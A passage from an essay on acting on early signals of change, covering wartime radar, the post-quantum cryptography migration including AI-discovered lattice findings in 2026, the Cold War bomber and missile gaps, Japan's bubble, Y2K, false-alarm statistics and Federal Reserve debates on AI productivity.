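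The Air Ministry funded the work in stages to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and each much larger payment depended on the results of the stage before. It provided roughly £12,000 for the first year, and Watson-Watt's team moved to Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast, to measure distance by timing the return of short radio pulses. By June they were tracking an aircraft at 17 miles, and by the end of the year at more than 40. In December the Treasury approved £60,000 for five stations around the Thames estuary, and in 1937 the government approved a chain of about twenty.

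The threshold rule shows why a test like this is worth so much. Suppose a false alarm costs F = 1, a miss costs M = 4, and the idea has a 30% chance of working. Without a test, the official should act, at an expected cost of 0.7. Now suppose a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the idea works. An official who follows the result has a 3% chance of rejecting a good idea and a 7% chance of accepting a bad one, so the expected cost falls to 0.03 × 4 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.19. The test is therefore worth up to 0.51, about half the cost of a false alarm. A day's flying and a borrowed transmitter cost a tiny fraction of the £10,000 at stake.

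Running the Daventry trial would have been a good decision even if the receiver had shown nothing, because the ministry would have lost two weeks and kept its money. The decision looks so good partly because people remember the trial that worked. The idea was also more likely to work than it may have seemed in London, since American and German researchers had already detected radio reflections from ships and aircraft.

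### A slow remedy: encryption and quantum computers

A field trial could not settle whether to replace the codes that protect the internet, because the threat was a machine that did not yet exist and replacing the codes would take many years. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret key or check each other's digital signatures. The common systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary machine, could solve both problems.

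In August 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, announced that it would move to "quantum resistant algorithms in the not too distant future". It advised partners who had not yet upgraded to its approved elliptic-curve systems not to spend heavily on that upgrade, and to prepare for the quantum-resistant algorithms instead. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, noted that the largest number a quantum computer had factored by then was 143. He had guessed that a practical machine was 30 to 40 years away, but he dropped the estimate because the NSA was behaving as if it would come much sooner.

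The notice was weaker evidence about quantum computers than Schneier thought, because the NSA has to keep some secrets for decades. The reason is clear from an inequality that Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, made popular. If x is the number of years that data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break it, there is a problem when

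x + y > z

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years (x), migration takes 8 years (y) and the threat is 15 years away (z). A message sent in year 7 under the old encryption must stay secret until year 17, but an enemy who recorded it can read it in year 15. Security specialists call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later". It exposes everything sent between year 5 and year 8, which is three years of traffic, or x + y − z. An agency with 25-year secrets and a 10-year migration would have to begin at once even if the threat were 34 years away, so the NSA could have accepted Schneier's guess and still issued its notice.

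*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) compared the problem to learning that someone will soon invent a universal lock pick. Most people would change their locks before the first break-in. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) put the chance of a quantum computer breaking a standard form of RSA at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. With these estimates, the inequality can be combined with the threshold rule. An organisation starting in 2015 with a 10-year secret and an 8-year migration would have secrets exposed if the machine arrived by 2033, which Mosca's estimates made more likely than not. It should have started migrating unless a needless migration would cost more than the leaked secrets.

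Choosing a replacement was the slow part. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 as complete a year later. Researchers then spent years attacking them. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattice problems, which involve finding particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions.

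Governments then had to get people to use them. According to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, an executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change how they sign data. Mosca's inequality explains the order of the deadlines. An enemy can record a message today and read it later, but forging a signature requires breaking the code while people still trust it, so x is close to zero for signatures. NIST wrote in October that these dates "leave little margin". After 2035, NIST's standards would no longer permit the old systems at all, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

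### The risk of moving too early

The new systems could also have hidden flaws. SIKE, one of the proposals that NIST received, used elliptic curves in a different way from existing systems. It had unusually small keys, and its underlying idea had survived more than ten years of study. In July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition as a possible addition to the first standards. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer. Because the attack needed no quantum computer, anyone who had replaced RSA with SIKE alone would have been less safe than if they had kept RSA.

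Google and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, combined with a conventional elliptic-curve system so that an attacker would have to break both. The SIKE half later turned out to offer no protection, but the conventional half still protected the traffic. Such a hybrid requires some extra computing but removes most of the risk of moving early. If the old system has a 15% chance of failing in a given period and the new one independently has a 10% chance, the chance that both fail is 1.5%.

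That figure holds only if the two failures are independent. Two systems based on closely related mathematics could both be broken by the same discovery, just as three executives repeating one consultant count as only one sign.

### The findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices that one of its AI models had found. The most important was a new quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems used in the NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack did not break the standards. It was written by a group of outside cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks before publication.

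The attack matters because of how its difficulty grows with problem size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps on a problem of size 256, 2¹²⁸ at size 512 and 2²⁵⁶ at size 1,024. A new one might take 2⁶⁴, 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so making the problem bigger would add much less security than designers had assumed. For the real attack, CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also gain strength by adding more blocks of size 256, not by using bigger blocks, so the result does not carry over directly.

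This was an early sign against the remedy itself, and CIRG expected the attack to improve. It still recommended continuing the move, because a much smaller quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves. It advised organisations to use the highest security level they could, to combine systems with different mathematical foundations, and to build software that lets engineers quickly replace a broken system. The last measure changes F, because an organisation that can easily swap its encryption can correct a wrong choice of system.

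Two days later, in a separate warning about the old systems, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" the transition. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said these discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages are compatible under Mosca's inequality, though some readers thought they contradicted each other. When y is many years, an organisation has to hurry long before the danger arrives. The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data.

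On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also brought forward the target for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

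Outsiders had less evidence for judging the danger than it appeared, because nearly all the public signs went back to the same private disclosures. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's call on 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. British officials confirmed the discovery and saw "no immediate threat". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's own guidance that there might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

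Other features of the episode are better evidence. Two competing laboratories found weaknesses separately, and other experts can check an attack on a code by running it on a small example, unlike an executive's story. The companies are paying to move their own systems years early, and like Greenspan's equipment orders, this spending is more convincing than a statement. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti says in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) that public warnings like this from the NSA are "quite rare", so this one has a high likelihood ratio. A real weakness is therefore close to certain, but it is much less clear how many resources the attack needs and how soon a hostile government or criminal group could find it.

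If z has fallen sharply, to 2 years for example, some of the damage can't be undone. With secrets that must last 10 years and a migration that takes 8, the inequality implies that 16 years of traffic are exposed, including the past 8. Nothing can protect messages that someone has already recorded, but cutting the migration to 1 year would still protect 7 years of future traffic, so the companies' new deadline makes sense.

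A hurried migration has its own F. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) fears a rushed repeat of the work before 2000, when programmers fixed two-digit dates in old software, but without the years of planning and testing. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the change a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. NIST's reply on 3 December (NIST, 2026) came close to combining the two views. It expressed confidence in the agency's new standards and told organisations to speed up "with both urgency and care", starting with the systems where a failure would do most harm. It did not say which of the old systems were in trouble.

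NIST also said that it would soon publish a schedule with earlier dates for retiring the old systems, according to Soghoian. It had published the previous schedule five weeks before. A schedule made only of dates has to be rewritten whenever something changes, and organisations that have planned around it lose time waiting for the new version. NIST could name triggers in the new schedule, such as a public attack that brings the computing resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve below a stated level, and say which deadlines would then move and by how much.

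The next early signs may be harder to get. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. Secrecy gives defenders time if nobody else is close to the same discovery. But Anthropic and OpenAI noted that others outside the United States are also doing this research, and an American ban on looking for weaknesses would not stop a foreign team from finding them first.

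## Cases where the suspicion was wrong, overextended or too late

Greenspan was right about productivity and the Air Ministry about radar, but American defence officials were wrong twice between 1955 and 1961, when they believed the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in missiles. Other institutions have mistaken a boom for a technology shift, expected too much from a real shift, or recognised a lasting change years late.

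### The bomber gap

Soviet heavy bombers could carry nuclear weapons to American cities, and Western intelligence services had few ways of counting them. The Soviet Union first showed its jet heavy bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at a parade in 1954. According to the CIA's declassified history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown past the reviewing stand in different formations at an air display the next year. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts allowed for aircraft under repair and concluded that there might be 40, when there were probably only ten.

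Analysts forecast rapid growth in the Soviet bomber force because they assumed Soviet planners had the same goals as American planners. The United States was building a large force of B-52 jet bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to mass-produce an equivalent by the end of the decade.

In mid-1955 the secretary of the Air Force announced a 35% speed-up in B-52 production, to provide 500 aircraft by 1958 instead of 1959, according to Time. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, then held three months of hearings in 1956. The hearings concluded that the Soviet Union already had more bombers of the B-52 class than the United States, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons policy. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, disagreed. He called a proposed $1.16 billion increase in Air Force funds "phony" and said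 the Soviet Bison bomber was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a June 1956 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Senate still voted for nearly $1 billion more than the administration had requested, or about 3% of the defence budget.

In July 1956 the U-2, a new American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons. The White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s, according to the web history *Metz, France*. In November the CIA began giving Congress lower figures for Bison production without saying where they came from, and some members, who had never heard of the U-2, questioned the agency's motives. The flights were as quick and clear a test as the one at Daventry, but they settled the question only for the president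 and the few others who could know the results.

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers and kept about 100 of its other heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear, in service. The United States had built 744 B-52s by 1962. It would have built many of them without the "bomber gap" scare, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much the scare added to the cost.

### The missile gap

The next early signs were real. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. In October a Soviet rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had suspected such a missile programme for years, and they now forecast how fast it would grow.

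The table compares their estimates with what the Soviet Union had. The forecasts made in 1957 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, those from 1959 come from a declassified history released by the Department of Defense, and the 1961 figures come from the State Department Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Sources differ on whether two or four Soviet launchers were ready in 1960.

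| Made in | By | Estimate of Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 in 1960 | 2 to 4 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 in 1960 | 2 to 4 |
| 1959 | All agencies | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 | about 4 |
| September 1961 | All agencies | 10 to 25 at that date | about 4 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 100 in mid-1962 | 36 during 1962 |

The Soviet missile worked well but was very hard to deploy. It was twice the size of its American counterparts, and its fuel had to be kept too cold to store on board. Soviet planners decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts had correctly spotted a new technology but wrongly assumed it would spread quickly.

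The forecasting method made this worse. Until January 1960, the Pentagon estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. Politicians then compared this maximum with the number the United States planned. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in November 1959 that one factory had produced more than 250 ICBMs in a year. When his son asked why he was exaggerating, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He would have made the claim whether or not he had the missiles, so it should have carried almost no weight as evidence. The US Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and it stood to receive much of the money for a response. John F. Kennedy,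 who campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a Soviet missile lead, preferred the Air Force's estimates to the Eisenhower administration's.

Neil McElroy, Wilson's successor as defence secretary, argued that a gap in missiles would not matter while American bombers could still retaliate. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* accepted this but warned that Americans had underestimated Soviet technology before. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence officers told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range. This contradicted the official estimate, which had forecast 35 missiles on launchers by that summer.

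The U-2 could have settled the matter earlier, but flying it was risky. Eisenhower, who approved each flight himself, stopped all flights over communist countries in December 1956 after a Soviet protest. He allowed flights over the Soviet Union again only the following year, according to a CIA history held by DTIC, the Pentagon's document archive. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, then the only operational ICBM base. Satellite photographs began to provide the missing coverage that winter. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the satellites had covered more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers.

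By then the response was well under way. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris submarine programme and double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The United States ended the decade with 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines, though it had never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. Some of this build-up made sense anyway, since missiles hidden at sea or in underground silos are hard to destroy.

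The false alarm over the missile gap may also have made officials too relaxed afterwards. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States then underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. In his view, the belief that Americans always exaggerated the threat spread during this period of underestimation.

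### Shifts read into a boom

Japan's output grew by about 5% a year from 1987 to 1990, while consumer prices rose by just 0.1% in 1987 and 0.7% in 1988. Its companies led the world in cars and electronics. Many officials, investors and executives concluded that the economy could now grow faster permanently. A government agency had already forecast that Tokyo, as a world financial centre, would need about 250 skyscrapers' worth of new offices by 2000.

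The Bank of Japan cut its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to banks, from 5% to 2.5% between January 1986 and February 1987, and left it there until May 1989. Low inflation and the hope of faster potential growth made it easier to argue that a rise was unnecessary, but there were other reasons for low rates. The American government wanted Japanese rates kept low to stop the dollar from falling further, and Japanese exporters feared an even stronger yen.

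Inflation was low partly because imports had become cheap. The yen had doubled in value against the dollar between September 1985 and the end of 1987, and oil prices had collapsed in 1986. Neither change is evidence about output per hour.

The belief also created some of its own evidence. The value of a building or share that pays a steadily growing income is roughly:

value = yearly income / (discount rate − expected growth rate)

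With a discount rate of 6% and expected growth of 3%, a building that earns ¥1 million a year is worth about ¥33 million. If investors raise their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth ¥50 million. The owner borrows more against it and spends the money on new plant and offices. Output and investment rise, which seems to confirm the higher forecast.

Some people at the Bank of Japan were worried, including Yasushi Mieno, its senior deputy governor, who compared the economy to dry firewood that could easily catch fire. The bank let market interest rates drift up in the summer of 1987, then stopped when share prices crashed around the world in October. The FOMC of 1996 would not have thought its policy reckless, because a rate of 2.5% with inflation below 1% gives a real rate of about 2%, close to the American one in September 1996. The warning signs were a money supply growing by more than 10%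 a year and lending secured on land.

The Nikkei share index peaked at 38,915 at the end of 1989, about three times its 1985 level, and had fallen by more than 60% by August 1992. Commercial land prices in the biggest cities more than tripled and then fell for over a decade. Banks lost roughly ¥100 trillion on bad loans, about a fifth of annual output, and growth averaged about 1% a year for the rest of the 1990s. Consumer inflation never reached 4%, so the Bank of Japan could not have detected its mistake from the index it watched most closely.

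The economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott later estimated that total factor productivity, another name for multifactor productivity, grew by 2.4% a year from 1983 to 1991 and by 0.2% a year in the rest of the 1990s. An official who had seen the first figure in 1989 would have had some reason for optimism. But part of that growth came from the boom, because busy firms use their staff and machines more fully.

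The United States had a similar hope in the early 1980s, but it did much less damage. In May 1983 the Federal Reserve's staff put trend productivity growth at about 1%, rising to between 1¼% and 1½% the next year, and Paul Volcker, then chairman, called this "pessimistic", according to Anderson and Kliesen. A year later Volcker and Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Fed, pointed out that the boom in business equipment was almost entirely in electronics. In July 1984 Morris reported that firms expected extraordinarily high productivity from their new machines, but the staff turned out to be right.

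The FOMC raised interest rates anyway in 1984, to more than 11%, so the optimism did little harm. When the staff cited this episode to Greenspan in 1992, they had better grounds for caution than he acknowledged. The signs he relied on, enthusiastic executives and strong orders for computers, had appeared ten years earlier without a rise in trend productivity growth, so they were weak evidence. The signs of 1984 were arguably early rather than wrong, since the same technology did raise productivity from about 1995, but a signal that early doesn't help an official set a rate for the next six weeks.

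### Greenspan and the vanishing surplus

By 2001 few people doubted that American productivity growth had risen, and the debate had moved on to what this meant for the federal budget. On 25 January Greenspan told the Senate Budget Committee that faster productivity growth had transformed the budget outlook. The Congressional Budget Office was projecting surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. Greenspan argued that the government would soon have paid off all the debt it could buy back, and would then have to invest its surplus in private assets such as shares, where politicians might interfere. He thought it would be better to reduce the surplus before then, preferably by cutting taxes rather than increasing spending.

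A small change in the growth rate has a big effect on such projections. A government that collects 20% of a $10 trillion economy in taxes would collect about $1.5 trillion more over ten years if the economy grew by 6% a year instead of 5%, before adjusting for inflation. The tax cut that Congress passed that summer was expected to cost $1.35 trillion. A year later, the CBO lowered its estimate of the productivity trend by half a point. In this example, growth half a point below 5% would reduce revenue by about $0.7 trillion over the ten years.

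Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary, and Kent Conrad, the senior Democrat on the committee, both warned Greenspan beforehand that his testimony would encourage Congress to give up its budget discipline. He tried to guard against this by suggesting that Congress phase in the tax cuts and limit them if the surplus or the debt missed stated targets. This was a good trigger, in the sense used earlier. Several senators proposed something like it, but Congress did not adopt it, and the public mostly heard that Greenspan supported tax cuts.

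In the 2002 budget year, the US government ran a deficit of $158 billion instead of the projected surplus of $313 billion. Its deficits from 2002 to 2011 came to about $6 trillion, nearly $12 trillion off the forecast. The CBO later attributed a little over a quarter of the difference to economic and technical errors. The rest came from laws Congress passed, including those for the tax cuts and spending on two wars.

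Output per hour grew quickly in 2002 and 2003, so productivity growth was not the main reason the forecast failed. Tax revenue had also depended on the stock market, because investors paid tax on their gains and many employees paid tax on their share options. This revenue fell with share prices. Federal receipts dropped from $2.03 trillion in 2000 to $1.78 trillion in 2003, partly because of the tax cuts. Greenspan had been right about the shift in productivity, but he used it to support a forecast that also depended on high share prices, no recession and a restrained Congress.

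The tax cuts were also much harder to undo than a quarter-point change in interest rates. The 2001 law was due to expire at the end of 2010, but Congress extended it for two years and then made most of it permanent. The law set a date for Congress to reconsider the cuts but did not specify what findings should lead it to let them lapse.

### The slowdown officials kept calling temporary

American productivity growth fell sharply after 1973 and stayed low for about two decades. New technology did not cause the slowdown, but officials had the same problem of telling a new trend from a temporary dip. They expected the old growth rate to return.

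William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, argued in 1972 that productivity growth was slowing for lasting reasons, as workers moved into industries with lower output per hour. Few policymakers accepted this. After 1973 they could also blame the slowdown on the jump in oil prices and a deep recession, both of which looked temporary.

Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board who later ran Cyprus's central bank, used documents from the time to find out how much spare capacity officials thought the economy had. They had measured output against an estimate of potential output that kept growing at roughly 4% a year, as it had in the 1960s. If true potential growth falls to 3% and nobody notices, after five years officials will believe the economy can produce about 5% more than it can. They will then try to stimulate demand to use spare capacity that doesn't exist.

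A well-known formula for interest rates, published by the Stanford economist John Taylor in 1993, shows what this error does:

policy rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is negative when the economy has spare capacity, so overstating that capacity by five points lowers the interest rate the Taylor rule recommends by 2½ points. Orphanides found that estimates in the 1970s often overstated spare capacity by several points. When he put the figures officials had at the time into the rule, it recommended rates close to the ones they set. On his account, the FOMC followed a reasonable policy with badly wrong information.

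Other economists think this excuses the committee too much. John Taylor himself argued that the committee responded too weakly to inflation. Politics also played a part. Anderson and Kliesen cite research on the White House tapes, which found that President Nixon pressed the chairman, Arthur Burns, to follow policies that contradicted Burns's own earlier writings. But rates stayed too low for years after Nixon left office in 1974.

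The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimates of potential output in 1977 and again in 1979, four to six years after productivity growth slowed. A test on productivity data alone could not have detected a shift of that size much sooner. Consumer prices rose by 13% in 1979. To bring inflation down, the FOMC under Volcker let the federal funds rate go above 19% in 1981, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982. The late response did not cause all of this, because oil prices also rose steeply twice. But the damage was far larger than any plausible harm from lowering the estimate in 1975 and finding out later that the slowdown was temporary.

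### The year 2000 repairs

Some decisions remain disputed after the outcome is known. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers began to warn widely about this in the early 1990s. They had better early evidence than Greenspan, because they could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. Some shop terminals had already rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. Everyone agreed that the fault existed, but they were unsure how many systems had it and whether failures would spread from one organisation to another.

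Businesses and governments in the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs for the Year 2000 computer bug, according to a Commerce Department estimate, and worldwide estimates were $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. American officials lost the use of some spy satellite data for a few days. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff noticed the error only months later.

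The quiet New Year is almost useless for judging the decision. Suppose it was 90% likely if the danger was serious and the repairs worked, and 99% likely if the danger was exaggerated. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the danger was serious should lower that only to 48%.

Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin noted that Italy, Russia and many small businesses had made far fewer year 2000 repairs than American firms and also had few problems. He thought it would have been cheaper to fix most systems only after they failed. Defenders replied that these countries relied less on computers, and that their imported software had already been repaired by its makers. Both arguments have some merit. The critics' comparison suggests that small firms and schools overspent, but it is weak evidence about banks or telephone networks, where nearly all organizations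 made repairs and a failure in one could have spread to others.

### How often alarms are false

A few famous cases can't show how often a suspicion turns out to be wrong. The largest attempt to count false alarms comes from environmental and health policy. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner responded to critics who said that acting on early warnings leads governments to regulate harmless things. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

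They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. Their full list divides as follows.

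| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised, but no government action | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Dispute about one risk against another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on treating food with radiation, extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did little damage that year, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign.

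The 1976 flu campaign most resembles the decisions described so far. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and two theories about how often pandemics recur also suggested that a new one was due. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone, a small sum beside the $3.9 billion the 1968 pandemic had cost. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Six British volunteers were then infected with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor, but the campaign went ahead. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended vaccination in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness.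 By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and officials knew of 107 cases of the illness and six deaths.

Under the threshold rule, Ford had good reason to order the vaccine, since even a small chance of a pandemic justified the cost. The mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. Officials could have stored the doses and begun injections only after a second outbreak. This would have reduced protection somewhat, because distributing the doses takes weeks, but it would have allowed officials to stop before the vaccine harmed anyone.

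Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their count supports this less than it seems to, because four out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that held up, not the share of government actions that were mistaken. Measuring the second share would require a list of every precaution governments took, including the ones nobody wrote about. If governments acted in all the cases judged real, uncertain or false, then four of the 32 cases that the evidence had settled, or one in eight, were false alarms. Another 32 cases were uncertain, and the rate would fall to 6% if they all turned out to be real risks or rise to 56% if they all turned out to be harmless.

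The tests also make it hard for anything to count as a false alarm, because scientists can rarely show that a substance does no harm. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that an earlier version of the study had labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The 2013 list still puts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American and European regulators allow in food, among the real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

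Even a perfect count of false alarms would be hard to apply to technology shifts. Health agencies usually act only after legal reviews and cost-benefit tests, which Hansen and Tickner say make them slow. Institutions that demand strong evidence will have few false alarms and many late responses, so a low rate among cautious agencies doesn't show that acting earlier would also produce few false alarms. Suspected technology shifts can also involve rivals who exaggerate their strength, as Khrushchev did, a source of false alarms that chemical hazards lack.

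Selective memory also distorts the rate, because historians write more about cases where someone saw what others missed. Suppose that institutions act on 20 suspicions and five are right, and that historians write about four of the five successes but only three of the 15 false alarms. A reader who counts the published cases will think that early signs are right 57% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. Greenspan's stand in 1996 is a remembered success. In public health the distortion may be the opposite, since people remember a vaccine that caused deaths and forget one that sat unused in a warehouse. The cases in this section are also famous, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

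The FOMC's record is less selective because, as Anderson and Kliesen note, the Federal Reserve is the only central bank that releases verbatim transcripts of its meetings. The transcripts include the suspicions that proved wrong as well as the one that made Greenspan's reputation. In 1983–84, senior members suggested that the productivity trend had risen, but it had not. They suggested it again in 1992–93, about three years too early, and in 1995–96, when they were right. Three episodes are too few to estimate how often such suspicions are right. An institution that recorded every such suspicion at the time, with a probability, would eventually have enough of them to check its judgement.

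## The Federal Reserve and AI productivity in 2026

The Federal Reserve's record now includes a fourth suspected speedup in productivity. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, believes that AI will let the American economy grow faster without causing inflation. He argued for low interest rates on that basis in a newspaper article in December 2025, while the Trump administration was considering him for the job, but he voted to raise rates four months after becoming chairman.

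### The case for lower rates

Warsh argues that if AI lets firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, the economy can meet more demand before prices rise, and the Federal Reserve can set a lower interest rate than its models suggest. He wrote that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force" and that the Federal Reserve should drop its forecast of stagflation (weak growth with high inflation), according to Yung in *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*. He cites Greenspan in the 1990s as a precedent.

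Karl Smith, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, took the argument further in *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, which CSIS published the week Greenspan died. He argues that official statistics count AI investment as a rise in costs rather than a down payment on later gains. He reports that programmers now work almost exclusively with AI, and that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year. He warns that a central bank that relied on the statistics might raise rates, slow the building of data centres and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

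Smith is probably right that price indexes can't keep up with prices falling that fast. The error is also probably growing, and Baker's objection is that a measurement error leaves extra room for growth only if it is growing. In the August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) cited reports that the two leading AI laboratories were selling access to their models at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over 500% more than a year earlier. But Smith is wrong that the accounts treat all AI investment as a cost, because they count data centres and chips as investment, which is part of output.

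His historical example is also not very convincing. He praises Greenspan for keeping rates low in 1992 and 1993 during a productivity boom that had not yet shown up in the data, but economists date the boom to about 1995. Low rates made sense in 1992 because the recovery was weak.

Interest rates may also have only a modest effect on AI investment. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that this investment will reach nearly $3 trillion by 2028. If companies borrowed all of it, and a quarter-point rise in the policy rate raised their borrowing rates by the same amount, they would pay an extra $7.5 billion a year in interest. That is small compared with what the laboratories already earn, though a two-point rise would add $60 billion a year.

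### A gain that everyone expects

In February Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, pointed out that officials in the 1990s had debated whether to put off raising rates, not whether to cut them. He called the current situation "a cousin to the '90s". Later, as Warsh was about to take over, Goolsbee argued more generally that the right response to faster productivity growth depends on whether people see it coming. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes this argument as a choice between 1995 and 1999.

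If a new technology raises what an economy can produce from 100 units to 102 before anyone notices, and people go on spending as they did, demand reaches perhaps 101. Firms have spare capacity, and inflation eases. If everyone has heard about the technology, companies build early and shareholders spend their gains, so demand reaches 103 while the economy can still produce only 101. Prices then rise faster, even though the technology is just as good. The FOMC had seen this effect in Donald Kohn's simulation in the late 1990s, and Goolsbee added a way to tell which stage an economy is in.

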